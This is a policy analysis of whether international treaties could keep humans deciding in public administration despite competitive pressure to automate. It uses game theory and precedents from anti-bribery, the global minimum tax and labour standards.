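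Outside EU legislation, the international rules that cover most of government are usually voluntary or not yet in force, and those that already bind states tend to cover only narrow fields. The main exception is the Malabo Convention, which already binds states across most of government.

| Instrument | Binding force | Individual right | Functions covered | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding on EU states | Yes, but a law can authorise automation with safeguards | Most administration; not policing or national security | National regulators and courts; CJEU |
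| Council of Europe AI convention | Treaty, not yet in force | No right to a human decision | Public authorities' use of AI; not defence, and national security exempt | Reports to the other parties |
| OECD AI Principles | Political commitment | No | All uses of AI | OECD report due by May 2029, then at least every ten years |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Political commitment | No, but recommends access to staff who can correct a decision | All uses of AI | State reports every four years |
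| Convention 108+, Article 9(1)(a) | Treaty, not yet in force | Yes, to have one's views considered, unless a law authorises automation | Public and private sectors, with exceptions | Committee of the parties |
| Malabo Convention, Article 14(5) | Treaty, in force for its parties | Yes, against solely automated evaluation of personal aspects | Public and private sectors, with exceptions | National regulators; African Union reports |
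| EU-US passenger records agreement, Article 7 | Binding on the United States | No new right under US law | US use of passenger records from the EU | Joint reviews |
| EU passenger data directive, Articles 6(5) and 7(6) | Binding on EU states except Denmark | Yes, with a human check of every match | Fighting terrorism and serious crime | National regulators and courts; Commission; CJEU |
| ICAO Annex 9 | Binding unless a state notifies a difference | No | Passenger records | Notices of differences; ICAO audits of security provisions |
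| EU-US Umbrella Agreement, Article 15 | Binding on both sides | Possibility of human intervention where a law authorises automation | Data exchanged for policing and criminal justice | Joint reviews |

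## When would a shared commitment remove the competitive penalty?

A shared commitment can remove the competitive penalty only among governments that would prefer that all of them keep humans deciding than that all of them automate. Even those governments will abandon the commitment if they can gain an advantage by cheating, or if too much of their competition comes from countries that didn't join.

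### The cost and the penalty

Suppose a country's authorities make 2 million decisions about individuals a year, and an official spends ten minutes checking each one before it takes effect. The checks would take about 333,000 hours a year and, at €40 an hour, cost about €13.3 million, or €6.67 per decision.

If every rival pays for the same checks, nobody falls behind. If rivals automate instead, the €13.3 million cost becomes a competitive penalty only to the extent that they gain from being cheaper or faster. A battery maker might build its factory in a country that issues permits in a week rather than one that takes six months. A rival might also spend its savings on tax inspectors or soldiers and become a more capable state. But €13.3 million is only €1.33 per person in a country of 10 million, so speed probably matters more than money.

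Suppose the country loses €5 million a year in tax because firms move to faster rivals. Including that loss, human checks cost it €18.3 million a year, and a shared commitment can save it at most the €5 million. The government may also value human decisions, for instance because they prevent errors and earn public trust. A commitment can change whether it wants to keep its officials only if it puts that value between €13.3 million and €18.3 million a year. At €20 million, it will keep them without a commitment, and at €10 million, it will want to replace them even if its rivals don't replace theirs.

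Suppose instead that the country relies on later review. If software refuses 400,000 of the 2 million applications and 6% of those people appeal, roughly the share in Brazil, officials would have 24,000 appeals to review. At an hour each, the reviews would cost only €960,000, and they wouldn't delay anybody else's application. A government that promises only later review gives up less, so it has less reason to break its promise.

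### Does competition push states to replace officials?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, without any AI system seizing power. It argues that states have served their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Officials can also question or refuse an order. A government that could manage without all these people would have less reason to care what they wanted.

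Competition could push governments to give AI more power even if they disliked the result. A country that relies on humans for defence, economic development or regulation might fall behind one that relies more on AI. Kulveit and colleagues cite another study's warning that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". They discuss rules requiring human oversight as one remedy, but expect such rules to work poorly if few countries adopt them, because the strongest economies might then be the ones where people have the least say. They think success depends on international coordination, and that even coordinated limits on AI would mostly delay the problem.

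The argument has some historical support. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad found, using two centuries of data, that states adopted new technology faster when power was spread more evenly among them and competition was therefore stronger. But this evidence is about technology in general, and a government that feared its neighbours could buy AI for its army without adopting it in its benefits office.

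Countries don't compete over much of public administration. People don't move to Sweden, and companies don't build factories there, because its software refuses housing benefit claims faster. Competition is more plausible for building permits, company registration, customs clearance and visas for skilled workers. Housing benefit could affect competition only through the taxes that pay the officials, and €1.33 per person won't drive many people abroad. A government that wants humans to decide these claims can therefore employ them without an international commitment.

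Kulveit and colleagues list administrative efficiency and tighter control as separate incentives to automate. Software works around the clock and may cost less in the long run. It also doesn't take bribes or object to orders on grounds of conscience, which some governments will like more than they should. A treaty would leave these incentives in place. American states have mixed motives too. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by state AI committees, found that some states wanted an edge in the AI economy, while ten reports discussed how AI could improve the government's own operations. Arkansas, for example, wanted more efficient and responsive services, and would presumably want them even without competition from other states.

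Authorities also have to keep up with private companies. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that US agencies that fall behind technologically become weaker in dealing with well-resourced firms. A tax office whose staff read every file might face a multinational whose AI can produce thousands of pages of argument overnight. A treaty between governments wouldn't slow the multinational down, and it could leave every tax office that joined at the same disadvantage.

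Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the problem worse, and leave out the opposition that would slow it down. Civio's court victory in Spain and the Finnish parliamentary committee's objections give this criticism some support in public administration. But a government can face opposition at home and pressure from abroad at the same time, so the criticism makes the outcome less certain but doesn't show that the pressure is weak.

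In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that competition between states would be strong enough to make their leaders give up control. Only a few states lead in AI, and he expects them to face a repeated prisoners' dilemma, in which stable cooperation is possible. He may well be right about presidents protecting their own power, but they care much less about whether a tenant gets a human reviewer. Two governments could also be in a situation other than a repeated prisoners' dilemma.

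### Three games between two states

Suppose two states each choose whether to keep humans deciding or to automate. The table ranks the four outcomes for one state, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The other state ranks them the same way from its own side.

| Outcome for the state | Prisoners' dilemma | Assurance game | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| It automates alone | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Both keep humans | 3 | 4 | 2 |
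| Both automate | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| It keeps humans alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the *prisoners' dilemma*, each state does better by automating, whatever the other does. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if the other keeps humans, and 2 instead of 1 if the other automates. So both automate and get 2, although both would have got 3 by keeping humans. A promise not to automate doesn't help by itself, because even a state that fully trusts its partner to keep the promise gains by breaking it.

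A government that values human decisions at €16 million a year could easily be in this position. If both states keep humans, it is €2.7 million better off than if both automate. But if it automates alone and attracts the €5 million in tax that its rival loses, it does better still.

The *assurance game* swaps the 4 and the 3. Each state prefers to keep humans as long as the other does, and automates only if it fears the other will. The same government would be playing this game if most of the firms leaving its rival went to a third country, so that automating alone brought in only €2 million.

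Partial trust is enough to solve an assurance game. Let p be the probability that the other state keeps humans deciding. Keeping humans has an expected payoff of 4p + 1(1 − p), and automating has one of 3p + 2(1 − p), so keeping humans is the better choice when p is above one half. A public declaration could raise p above that level, even if it were as unenforceable as the OECD principles, provided it was specific enough for each government to know what the other had promised. The OECD's wording, "capacity for human agency and oversight", is probably not specific enough.

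In *deadlock*, each government would rather they both automated than both kept humans deciding, so neither wants a pact. The government that values human decisions at only €10 million is in this position, because it would be €3.3 million a year worse off under a pact that both sides fully honoured.

Governments in deadlock may be right to reject a pact that keeps officials deciding claims. If software decides claims better than officials do, such a pact would harm applicants, and Davidson argues that refusing to hand decisions to an AI system that reliably serves people's interests could be a grave mistake. But the numbers in the table reflect the governments' preferences. A tenant might rank the outcomes differently, since the city saves the reviewer's wages while she suffers the consequences of the software's mistakes. In that case, she needs voters or judges in her own country to change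 the government's priorities, because foreign competition isn't the obstacle.

The economist Scott Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, warns against assuming that an international problem is an assurance game just because many are. States can solve assurance games without enforcement, but a prisoners' dilemma needs some kind of enforcement. The opposite mistake is also possible. Two governments that would both happily keep their officials may both automate because each assumes the other is waiting to cheat.

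Incentives to compete can also differ from one office to the next. Two neighbouring countries might face a prisoners' dilemma over factory permits but have no rivalry over pensions. A pact covering all of public administration would then require unnecessary promises about pensions in order to get promises about permits, which are hard to keep.

### When a breach stays hidden

In Davidson's repeated prisoners' dilemma, a shared commitment can remove the competitive penalty because a state that cheats this year can lose its partner's cooperation later. Suppose two states agree that both will automate for good once either catches the other cheating. An honest state gets 3 a year. A cheat gets 4 a year until its partner finds out, and 2 a year after that.

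Governments usually care less about later years than about this one. The discount factor, written δ, measures how much less. If δ is 0.9, a payoff next year counts for 90% as much as the same payoff now, and a payoff in two years counts for 81%. If a breach stays hidden for k years, the two choices are worth:

- Keeping the pact: 3/(1 − δ)
- Breaking it: [4(1 − δᵏ) + 2δᵏ]/(1 − δ)

The government keeps its promise if 3 is at least 4 − 2δᵏ, or in other words if:

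δᵏ ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 0.5

The numerator is what the cheating party gains each year while the breach is hidden, and the denominator is how far its payoff falls once the partner retaliates. δ must be at least 0.5 if discovery takes one year, 0.79 if it takes three, and about 0.87 if it takes five.

For a government with a δ of 0.7, honesty is worth 10 in total, while cheating is worth about 8.7 if discovery takes a year and about 11 if it takes three. The government would therefore honour a pact if cheating took a year to discover but break it if discovery took three, even though its opinion of human decisions was the same.

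The discount factor must also account for the chance that the pact will end for some other reason. Suppose ordinary impatience gives a δ of 0.95, and there is a 20% chance each year that an election or a leap in AI will end the pact. The combined discount factor is then 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, which is high enough to sustain the pact if discovering a breach takes two years, but not if it takes three.

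Delay is a problem even for agreements with strong enforcement. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, describes how the United States imposed steel tariffs in 2002 that broke World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. The United States lifted them in late 2003, shortly before the EU was due to retaliate with tariffs on goods that included citrus fruit from Florida, an important state in the coming presidential election. The threat worked, but Barrett thinks the long wait for retaliation probably made breaking the rules attractive in the first place.

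Everyone could see the steel tariffs, but a breach of a human-decision pact could be harder to detect. A government could keep its officials in place and cut their time to 96 seconds a case. Other governments might take years to notice that the review had become nominal, if they could establish it at all.

Better AI could strain the pact further by raising the payoff from automating alone. If that payoff rose from 4 to 6 and nothing else changed, δᵏ would have to be at least (6 − 3)/(6 − 2), or 0.75. With a three-year delay, δ would need to be at least about 0.91. A pact that is stable today could therefore fail in a few years, even if every member still valued human decisions as much as when it signed. Kulveit and colleagues warn more generally that the incentive to get round a restriction grows with the value lost by following it.

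### Why more members make a pact harder to enforce

Retaliation deters cheating only if the other members would carry it out. Barrett (1998) argues in *A Theory of International Cooperation* that because nobody can force a sovereign state to join or obey a treaty, the treaty has to be *self-enforcing*. Members must have nothing to gain by leaving or cheating, and if one does cheat, the others must prefer punishing it to leaving it unpunished.

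The threat to automate permanently fails this test even with two states, because both know that once the cheating is discovered, they would be better off resuming the pact. In Barrett's alternative, the state that cheated makes amends by keeping humans for as long as it cheated, while its partner automates. Both then return to the pact. This milder punishment leads to exactly the same condition on δ, and it is more believable because the injured state gets 4 a year while it punishes and only 3 if it forgives.

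With three states, the same threat can fail. Barrett's model covers any number of states, and the prisoners' dilemma above is one case of it. Each state starts with 2 points and gains 2 for every state that keeps humans, including itself, but loses 3 if it keeps them. With two states, this gives the dilemma's payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1. If three states all keep humans, each gets 5. If one of them has cheated and must make amends, the other two get 4 each while they punish it, but would get 5 each if they forgave it at once. So they forgive it, and because the cheat can predict this, the threat doesn't deter it.

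Barrett finds that the number of states that can fully cooperate is at most (b + c)/d. Here c is the payoff a state gives up to cooperate, and b and d are what each cooperating state adds to the payoffs of a defecting state and a cooperating state, respectively. In the example, the limit is (2 + 3)/2, or 2.5, so at most two states can fully cooperate. The limit depends on how the rivalry works. If extra states only divided the same rivalry among more competitors, three could fully cooperate, but not four.

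Some problems allow agreements with far more members. In one of Barrett's examples, 150 countries can all cooperate because each gives up 149 and gets back 150, a net gain of 1. Barrett concludes that a treaty can sustain full cooperation worldwide only when the total gains are small, "when a global agreement isn't really needed". He deliberately keeps his model simple, treating all countries as identical and examining only when full cooperation is possible, so it does not rule out partial agreements that do some good.

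Retaliation is especially awkward in a human-decision pact. To punish a violation by automating, a government would have to replace its own reviewers with software. A tenant, for example, would lose her human reviewer because another government had broken the pact. An EU government might be unable to retaliate this way, given the CJEU's statements on human intervention in SCHUFA. A government willing to do so quickly probably wanted to automate already. Members would need some other penalty, such as withholding data, which gave the EU its leverage over airline passenger records.

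States can also free-ride legally by never joining. Suppose five states have the same payoffs as before and two of them sign a pact. Each member gets 3, and each of the three outsiders gets 6. An outsider that joined would get only 5, and a member that left would destroy the pact and get 2. No state gains by switching, so the pact is stable with only two members.

Barrett argues that a treaty that can stop members from leaving can also stop them from cheating, since the worst a cheat can do is behave as if it had never joined. But he assumes that every state can see what the others do. A state has to announce that it is leaving a treaty, whereas it can reduce human review to a formality without telling anyone, so a treaty that deters withdrawal may not deter cheating.

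Requiring a minimum number of ratifications before a treaty takes effect could solve the free-rider problem, but only if the states that ratify can convince a holdout that they would abandon the treaty rather than go ahead without it. Suppose the treaty needs all five states. If the states expect this rule to hold, any one that refused would get 2 instead of 9, so all of them would join. But if four had ratified and the fifth held out, the four would get 7 each by going ahead without it and 2 each by giving up. They would be strongly tempted to change the rule, and the holdout would then get 10.

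In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) ask why countries that expect to benefit from free-riding would bind themselves with a minimum participation rule. In their model, a binding minimum can hold together a coalition of some countries, but not all of them. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more parties than the minimum, and he infers that the rule usually serves to coordinate governments so that none has to go first alone. Such coordination would be enough in an assurance game. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs only five ratifications to enter into force, far too few for most governments to think the treaty depends on them.

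### What outsiders do to the calculation

A pact removes only the part of the penalty that comes from its members. If members account for 60% of the competition a country faces, about 40% of the penalty remains. In the earlier example, the pact would cut the penalty from €5 million to €2 million. The government that values human decisions at €16 million would then pay €13.3 million for its officials and lose €2 million to countries outside the pact, leaving it €0.7 million better off than if every country automated.

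Leakage could wipe out that gain. Firms that would have moved from one member to another for faster permits may move to a non-member instead. If a third of the €3 million that the pact was supposed to save is lost this way, the remaining penalty is €3 million, or 60% of the original. The government is then €0.3 million worse off than if everyone had automated, so it has no reason to sign.

The 60% is a share of the rivalry a country faces, and it depends little on the number of members. Having one large neighbour that courts the same companies join would reduce the country's penalty more than having forty small states that hardly compete with it join. The share also varies with the kind of decision. A pact among EU members might remove most of the penalty on permits for factories that have to be inside the single market, but almost none on work visas for engineers whose alternative is California.

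A government might try to draw others into a commitment by offering to do more if they do too. Barrett's account of climate talks gives little reason to expect this to work. At Kyoto, the European Union offered to cut its emissions by 15% if other rich countries did the same, but they refused and the EU settled for 8%. A conditional promise reassures a government that already wants to cooperate, but it doesn't give a free-rider any new reason to cooperate.

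Penalties for outsiders can help, if members are willing to apply them. Trade restrictions usually also hurt the countries that impose them, so threats to use them are often not credible. Barrett notes that leakage can make such threats more credible, because members that are losing business to outsiders have something to gain by shutting them out. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that India signed in 1992 after its potential market shrank and members promised to help pay its costs. Members of a human-decision pact would find it harder to choose a target, because pension decisions can't be stopped at the border the way refrigerators can.

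### Why high compliance may mean little

States keep most of their treaty promises, and few treaties punish states that break them. Some scholars, notably Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, conclude that punishment is largely unnecessary. They attribute most breaches to vague wording, a lack of money or staff, or changes that governments couldn't control, and they recommend clearer rules, practical help and openness.

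Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, think this misreads the evidence. They imagine a school district whose orchestras rehearse 75% less after cuts to music teaching. To find out whether the cuts did any harm, a school board member goes to fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts equally few wrong notes in both and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her district's orchestras have probably switched to easier pieces.

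Governments choose which treaties to write and tend to avoid promises they expect to break. Downs and colleagues therefore measure a treaty's *depth*, meaning how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. We learn almost nothing from perfect compliance with a shallow treaty. Barrett's example is the UN's 1992 climate convention, which nearly every country had joined and every member obeyed, because it didn't require anyone to cut emissions.

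Deeper treaties need more enforcement because they make cheating more profitable. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100% without an agreement. In their model, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if a country that cheats would face two periods of retaliation. The deepest treaty they can sustain cuts tariffs by about 37%, and it holds only if retaliation would last forever.

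Downs and colleagues found the same pattern in real agreements. SALT II, the 1979 US-Soviet arms treaty, had no serious enforcement and let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%. When governments cut trade barriers much further in the 1990s, they also gave the WTO a quicker and more automatic way to authorise retaliation. Downs and colleagues admit that some later arms treaties made deep cuts with little enforcement, but they reply that the Soviet system was collapsing at the time, so nobody can say what the Soviets would have done without the treaties. That is reasonable, but it shows how hard depth is to measure, because it always depends on a guess about what would have happened without the agreement.

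Chayes and Chayes's point still matters for human review, because an understaffed authority can end up reviewing cases in name only without anyone deciding to cheat. If an official's caseload rises from 100 a day to 300 over a year, more staff would help more than punishing her government. Retaliation would make more sense against a government that had deliberately cut her time per case to get ahead of its neighbours.

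A treaty that required only "appropriate" human oversight would probably achieve near-perfect compliance and remove almost none of the competitive penalty, because members could go on automating as planned. Suppose instead that when an authority refused someone's claim, the treaty gave that person the right to have a human reconsider it. Finland would comply without changing anything, since its law already provides this right. Sweden would have to amend its Administrative Procedure Act and perhaps hire more officials, so Sweden's compliance would be a much better test of the treaty.

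## Have international agreements removed this kind of penalty before?

No agreement has completely removed this kind of penalty. The global minimum tax came closest, because it lets countries that join collect the tax that others fail to charge. A treaty against foreign bribery led companies from its member states to bribe less, but some of their competitors probably bribed more as a result. International labour standards have the weakest enforcement of the three, and governments seem to undercut each other more by failing to enforce their labour laws than by repealing them.

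### Bribery: from one country's law to a treaty

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. The companies complained that they were losing business to foreign competitors that could still pay bribes. Germany let its companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income until the late 1990s. In 1988 Congress amended the act to require the government to seek similar commitments from other countries. The United States had kept its strict rule for twenty years by the time many of its rivals agreed to one, when they signed the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention at the end of 1997.

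Each member of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention promises to prosecute its own companies for bribing officials anywhere in the world. According to the OECD's *5 key data insights* (2026), the 47 countries in the group that monitors the convention account for over two-thirds of world exports and almost 90% of outgoing foreign investment. China and India are not among them.

The members review each other in phases. Reviewers first check whether a country has the right laws and then whether it applies them. A third phase, which began in 2010, focuses on enforcement. The country under review can't veto the report, and the OECD publishes it. Members can also put pressure on each other in person. The OECD (2025) describes a high-level mission to Peru, partly about the independence of the country's prosecutors. But the convention has no fines or trade sanctions for a government that ignores its reviewers.

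Some governments ignore OECD reviews on foreign bribery, or at least respond slowly. Belga News Agency's *OECD: Belgium must strengthen fight against foreign bribery* reports that Belgium had improved its law since its 2013 review but had convicted only five people and punished no companies. In July 2026, the OECD's *The Slovak Republic needs to address serious deficiencies* criticised a recent attempt to dismantle Slovakia's whistleblower protection office. By the end of 2024, the 46 parties to the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention had convicted or sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings, but 16 of the parties had never reported a penalty of any kind.

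The stricter reviews seem to have made a difference overall. Members enforced 259 cases from 2005 to 2009 and 641 in the five years after the third phase began, according to Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026) in *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes*.

### Did the bribery move to outsiders?

A company that pays bribes has good reason to lie about it, especially once its own government starts prosecuting. Jensen and Malesky (2017), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, addressed this problem by including a *list experiment* in an annual survey of foreign companies in Vietnam. Some managers see a list of harmless activities, others see the same list with bribery added, and each manager says only how many items apply. If the average is 0.25 higher for the longer list, about a quarter of the companies have paid a bribe, but nobody can tell which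 ones.

About a quarter of the companies had paid bribes when registering in Vietnam. After the third phase began, that share fell by nearly 20 percentage points among companies from member countries, most of them Japanese or South Korean. The fall came from companies based in the few countries that actively prosecuted bribery. Bribery increased among companies from countries outside the convention, mainly Taiwan and Singapore. The results for bribes to win government contracts were unclear.

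The increase among outsiders might have been unrelated to the convention, since many observers thought corruption was growing anyway after Vietnam joined the WTO in 2007. Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021), in *“Leakage” in International Regulatory Regimes*, offered a way the convention could have contributed. In their model, a company can enter a market honestly or pay a bribe, which costs extra but guarantees entry. Profits shrink as more companies enter. When prosecution makes bribery riskier for companies from member countries, some of them stay away, which leaves more profit for those that enter. A bribe then becomes a better investment for companies from outside the convention.

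The Duke Center for International Development's *Did the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery?* tests its model on Vietnamese surveys from 2010 to 2017, each covering over 1,500 foreign investors. Companies from countries that enforced the convention made up a shrinking share of new arrivals, while the share from non-members and weak enforcers grew. Companies from the strict countries were also more likely to hide bribes by paying them through local subcontractors. The paper finds that the increase in bribery among non-members was large enough to offset the members' reduction.

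Vietnam is only one country, and companies from inside and outside the convention compete unusually hard there, so Crippa and colleagues looked at the whole world. They collected 658 alleged cases from 2000 to 2019 that first came to light outside the company's home country. They left out cases uncovered at home because including them would have made the countries with the most active prosecutors look the most corrupt. They paired each home country with each country where its companies might do business, and compared the number of cases before and after the home country entered the third phase.

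Bribery by companies from countries in the third phase fell relative to bribery by companies from other countries, and it fell most where the two groups competed most. The table gives the estimates in cases per 10,000 country pairs per year.

| Competition from companies outside the third phase | Relative fall in bribery | Attributed to members bribing less | Attributed to others bribing more |
|---|---|---|---|
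| Low | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Medium | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| High | 20 | 7 | 13 |

To split the figures in the last two columns, Crippa and colleagues assume that members' companies cut their bribery by the same 7 cases everywhere, and they attribute the rest to leakage. If they are right, the convention increased bribery in the most competitive markets, as the last row shows. But before the third phase, each of these member countries averaged 0.74 cases a year, or about 38 per 10,000 pairs when spread over 194 possible host countries. Their companies could therefore have cut their own bribery by 20 in the most competitive markets, with no leakage. The Vietnamese surveys make some leakage likely, but we can't tell how much from the global figures.

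Even with leakage, companies from strict countries may not lose overall. In *Do corporate regulations deter or stimulate investment?* (2025), Crippa found that shared anti-bribery rules changed the competition for foreign investment without necessarily harming the companies they covered. He argues that the rules deter companies from investing in extremely corrupt countries but help them in moderately corrupt ones, where a company that can't legally pay bribes has an excuse to refuse and may get the business more cheaply. A treaty requiring human decisions could give ministers a similar excuse. If an investor demanded that software approve its factory overnight, a minister could reply that the treaty required an official to look at the plans.

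### The American pause

On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered a 180-day pause in most enforcement of the FCPA. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores American Competitiveness and Security in FCPA Enforcement* (2025) made much the same complaint that companies had made after 1977, that the law put American companies at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. The United States had asked for the convention to reduce that disadvantage, but its government no longer thought the convention did enough.

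The pause lasted 119 days, according to Fenwick's *DOJ Unpauses FCPA Enforcement with New Limits*. Some prosecutions continued throughout, but others were dropped, including a case against two former executives of the technology company Cognizant, according to the Global Anticorruption Blog's *The Trump Administration’s Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (2025). Since June 2025, new cases have needed approval from senior officials. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *New York FCPA Conviction Reminds Companies To Remain Vigilant About Anticorruption Compliance* explains that, under the new guidelines, prosecutors also consider whether a bribe deprived identifiable American companies of a fair chance to compete. That gives them a reason to pursue foreign companies that beat American ones and to leave American bribe-payers alone.

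Cases against companies fell sharply, and Ethixbase360's *Top Five Takeaways from the 2025 FCPA Year in Review Webinar* counts only three in 2025. Individuals still face trial. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports two guilty pleas that month, over bribes in Latin America. Both cases go back many years, so they are weak evidence of how many new investigations prosecutors are opening.

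The American retreat matters more than one member's usually would, because US prosecutors also pursued other countries' companies. In Crippa and colleagues' data, 351 cases first came to light in a country that was neither the company's home nor the place of the bribe, and 231 of those came to light in the United States. The United States was partly making up for governments that wouldn't prosecute their own exporters. But its prosecutions may not have persuaded those governments to do more. Acorn and Allen find in *Transnational Legal Spillover* that an American case against a foreign company doesn't predict enforcement by its home country, once they account for how much the home country exports to corrupt places.

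Other countries have not rushed to leave. Ukraine joined the monitoring group in December 2025, and Indonesia, Mauritius and Thailand asked to join the convention that year. So far the pause looks more like one powerful member exempting itself than the start of a collapse.

### How far bribery resembles automated administration

Like a bribe, a nominal review is easy to hide, and a country's law may be a poor guide to what people do. A company that sells risk scores could play the same role as the subcontractors in Vietnam. An authority could buy a score from it and have an official sign whatever result the score implied, much as lenders relied on SCHUFA's scores.

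But bribery involves much more direct competition. When two companies bid for the same power station, the one that pays a bribe may win it. Only a few administrative decisions work like this, such as whether to permit a factory that could be built in either of two countries.

Leakage would also harm a human-decision pact differently from the convention. The convention exists to reduce bribery, so an outsider's bribe that replaces a member's bribe defeats its purpose. If Finland joined a human-decision pact and a non-member that used software to make decisions attracted some of its investors, Finland would lose money, but a Finnish claimant would still have a person to review her refusal. The pact would still protect the people it was meant to protect, even though it had not removed the competitive penalty, unless that penalty grew large enough for Finland to give up its commitment.

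### The minimum tax and its top-up

Countries have long used low taxes to attract multinational companies, and companies have shifted profits on paper to wherever the tax is lowest. A government that kept its rate high risked losing investment and revenue. In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed that multinationals with yearly revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% wherever they earn profits.

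The agreement doesn't force anyone to charge 15%. It lets other countries collect the difference. Suppose a German company earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%, and ignore the deductions that the rules allow. The company pays €5 million there, which is €10 million short of the minimum. RSM's *OECD package offers path for US multinational enterprises* sets out who may collect the shortfall, and in what order:

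1. The low-tax country itself can charge a *domestic top-up* and keep the €10 million.
2. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country, here Germany, can collect the money under the *income inclusion rule*.
3. If the home country doesn't either, other countries where the company operates can collect it under the *undertaxed profits rule*, which serves as a backstop.

The company pays €15 million in every case, so the low rate no longer attracts it. By staying out, the low-tax country only gives €10 million to Germany, which doesn't need its agreement or goodwill to collect the money. In the previous section's pacts, a member that kept its promise was worse off if others automated. Punishing them was also costly, whereas here the punishment raises revenue.

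The rules have applied only since 2024 in the first countries to adopt them, so there is no long record like the one on bribery. Early behaviour fits the theory, though. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15% for large multinationals in 2025. It had little reason to keep exempting companies that would have paid the same amount to other governments.

### The exemption for American companies

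The United States never adopted these rules and objected to other countries applying them to American companies. In 2025 Congress considered extra taxes on investors from those countries, but dropped the idea after the G7, a group of large wealthy democracies, reached a political agreement that June. Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026) explains that the G7 agreed to exclude groups with American parent companies from the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule, on the grounds that American law already taxes their profits robustly.

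The wider group of 147 countries and jurisdictions behind the minimum tax approved this arrangement on 5 January 2026, according to Göbel and Behrens in *Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package for global minimum tax agreed*. It covers financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026. Other countries can qualify if their tax systems are comparable, but only the United States qualified when the package came out. Each country that applies the minimum tax must write the exemption into its own rules. American groups still have to pay domestic top-up taxes (EY, 2026).

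The domestic top-up therefore matters much more than before. Suppose an American competitor of the German company also earns €100 million in the country with the 5% rate. If that country charges a domestic top-up, both companies pay €15 million. If it doesn't, the German company still pays €15 million, because Germany collects the rest, while the American one pays €5 million plus whatever the United States charges. The American minimum tax is calculated on a company's foreign profits as a whole, so a company that pays high taxes elsewhere may owe little more on the profits it earns in this country.

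The low-tax country now has the choice of dropping its top-up tax. It would become more attractive to American companies but would lose the German company's €10 million to Germany. A country whose multinationals are mostly American might be tempted to do this. The mechanism survives the exemption, but for American companies it depends on low-tax countries wanting the revenue more than the investment.

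### Could there be a top-up for human decisions?

A foreign government can collect missing tax because €10 million is worth the same to whichever government receives it, but it can't supply a missing human decision. If software in one country refuses a tenant housing benefit, an official in another country has no file, no authority over the claim and no money to pay it. Countries also hardly compete over housing benefit, so no country needs an equivalent of the top-up tax for it.

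A similar rule could work where a company needs to use one country's decision in another. Suppose software in a country outside the agreement licenses a medical device in a day for €500, while a member's officials take three months and charge €5,000. If the member accepts the outsider's licence, manufacturers will apply to the outsider, and the member's officials will soon have no applications to review. The member could instead require its own officials to check any device that only software has approved, and charge the manufacturer €5,000. The outsider's speed would then help only with sales outside the member's market, so the outsider might decide to have its own officials do the check and keep the fee. As with the minimum tax, the member could do this alone, and the company would pay for it.

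The same approach might suit aircraft parts, professional qualifications and some safety certificates. It would work best if the members were large markets, because a manufacturer can ignore a small one. Governments would also have to show that the charge covered a real check, or foreign exporters could reasonably call it a tariff.

A factory permit is harder to deal with, because the factory stands in the outsider's territory and no member has to approve it. Members could put a charge on the factory's products at the border, but they would need to work out how much of the price came from having software issue the permit. The tax shortfall is a percentage of a profit that accountants have already calculated, but nobody records what an official's judgement would have cost. A country that guessed too high would face trade disputes.

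### Labour standards: weak laws or weak inspectors?

For more than a century, governments have worried about losing out to countries with lower labour standards. When they founded the International Labour Organization (ILO) in 1919, its constitution said that a nation which failed to adopt humane conditions stood in the way of others that wanted to improve theirs. The ILO drafts conventions on matters such as working hours and child labour, and governments choose which to ratify. Governments report on their progress and experts comment on the reports, but the ILO has almost never taken stronger action against a country.

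Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, asked whether countries still compete by lowering their labour standards. Using data on 135 countries over 17 years, they measured how each country's standards changed with a weighted average of other countries' standards (a technique called spatial estimation). They found that a country tended to cut its standards when others cut theirs. The link was clearer in the enforcement of labour laws than in the laws themselves.

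A plausible reason for the difference is that repealing a law on working hours requires a vote in parliament and trade unions will fight it, whereas a ministry can leave forty inspectors' posts vacant without a vote and few people outside it will notice. The equivalent for human-decision rules is to keep the right to human review in the statute but give the official only 96 seconds for each case. A government that fears its rivals would probably find that easier than changing the law.

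Competition between countries can also change their laws. Olney (2010), in *A Race to the Bottom?*, studied employment protection rules, such as limits on dismissing workers. He found that weaker rules attracted more foreign investment, especially the kinds that can relocate easily, and that countries undercut each other's rules to get it. Britain changed its statute in 2025, citing economic growth.

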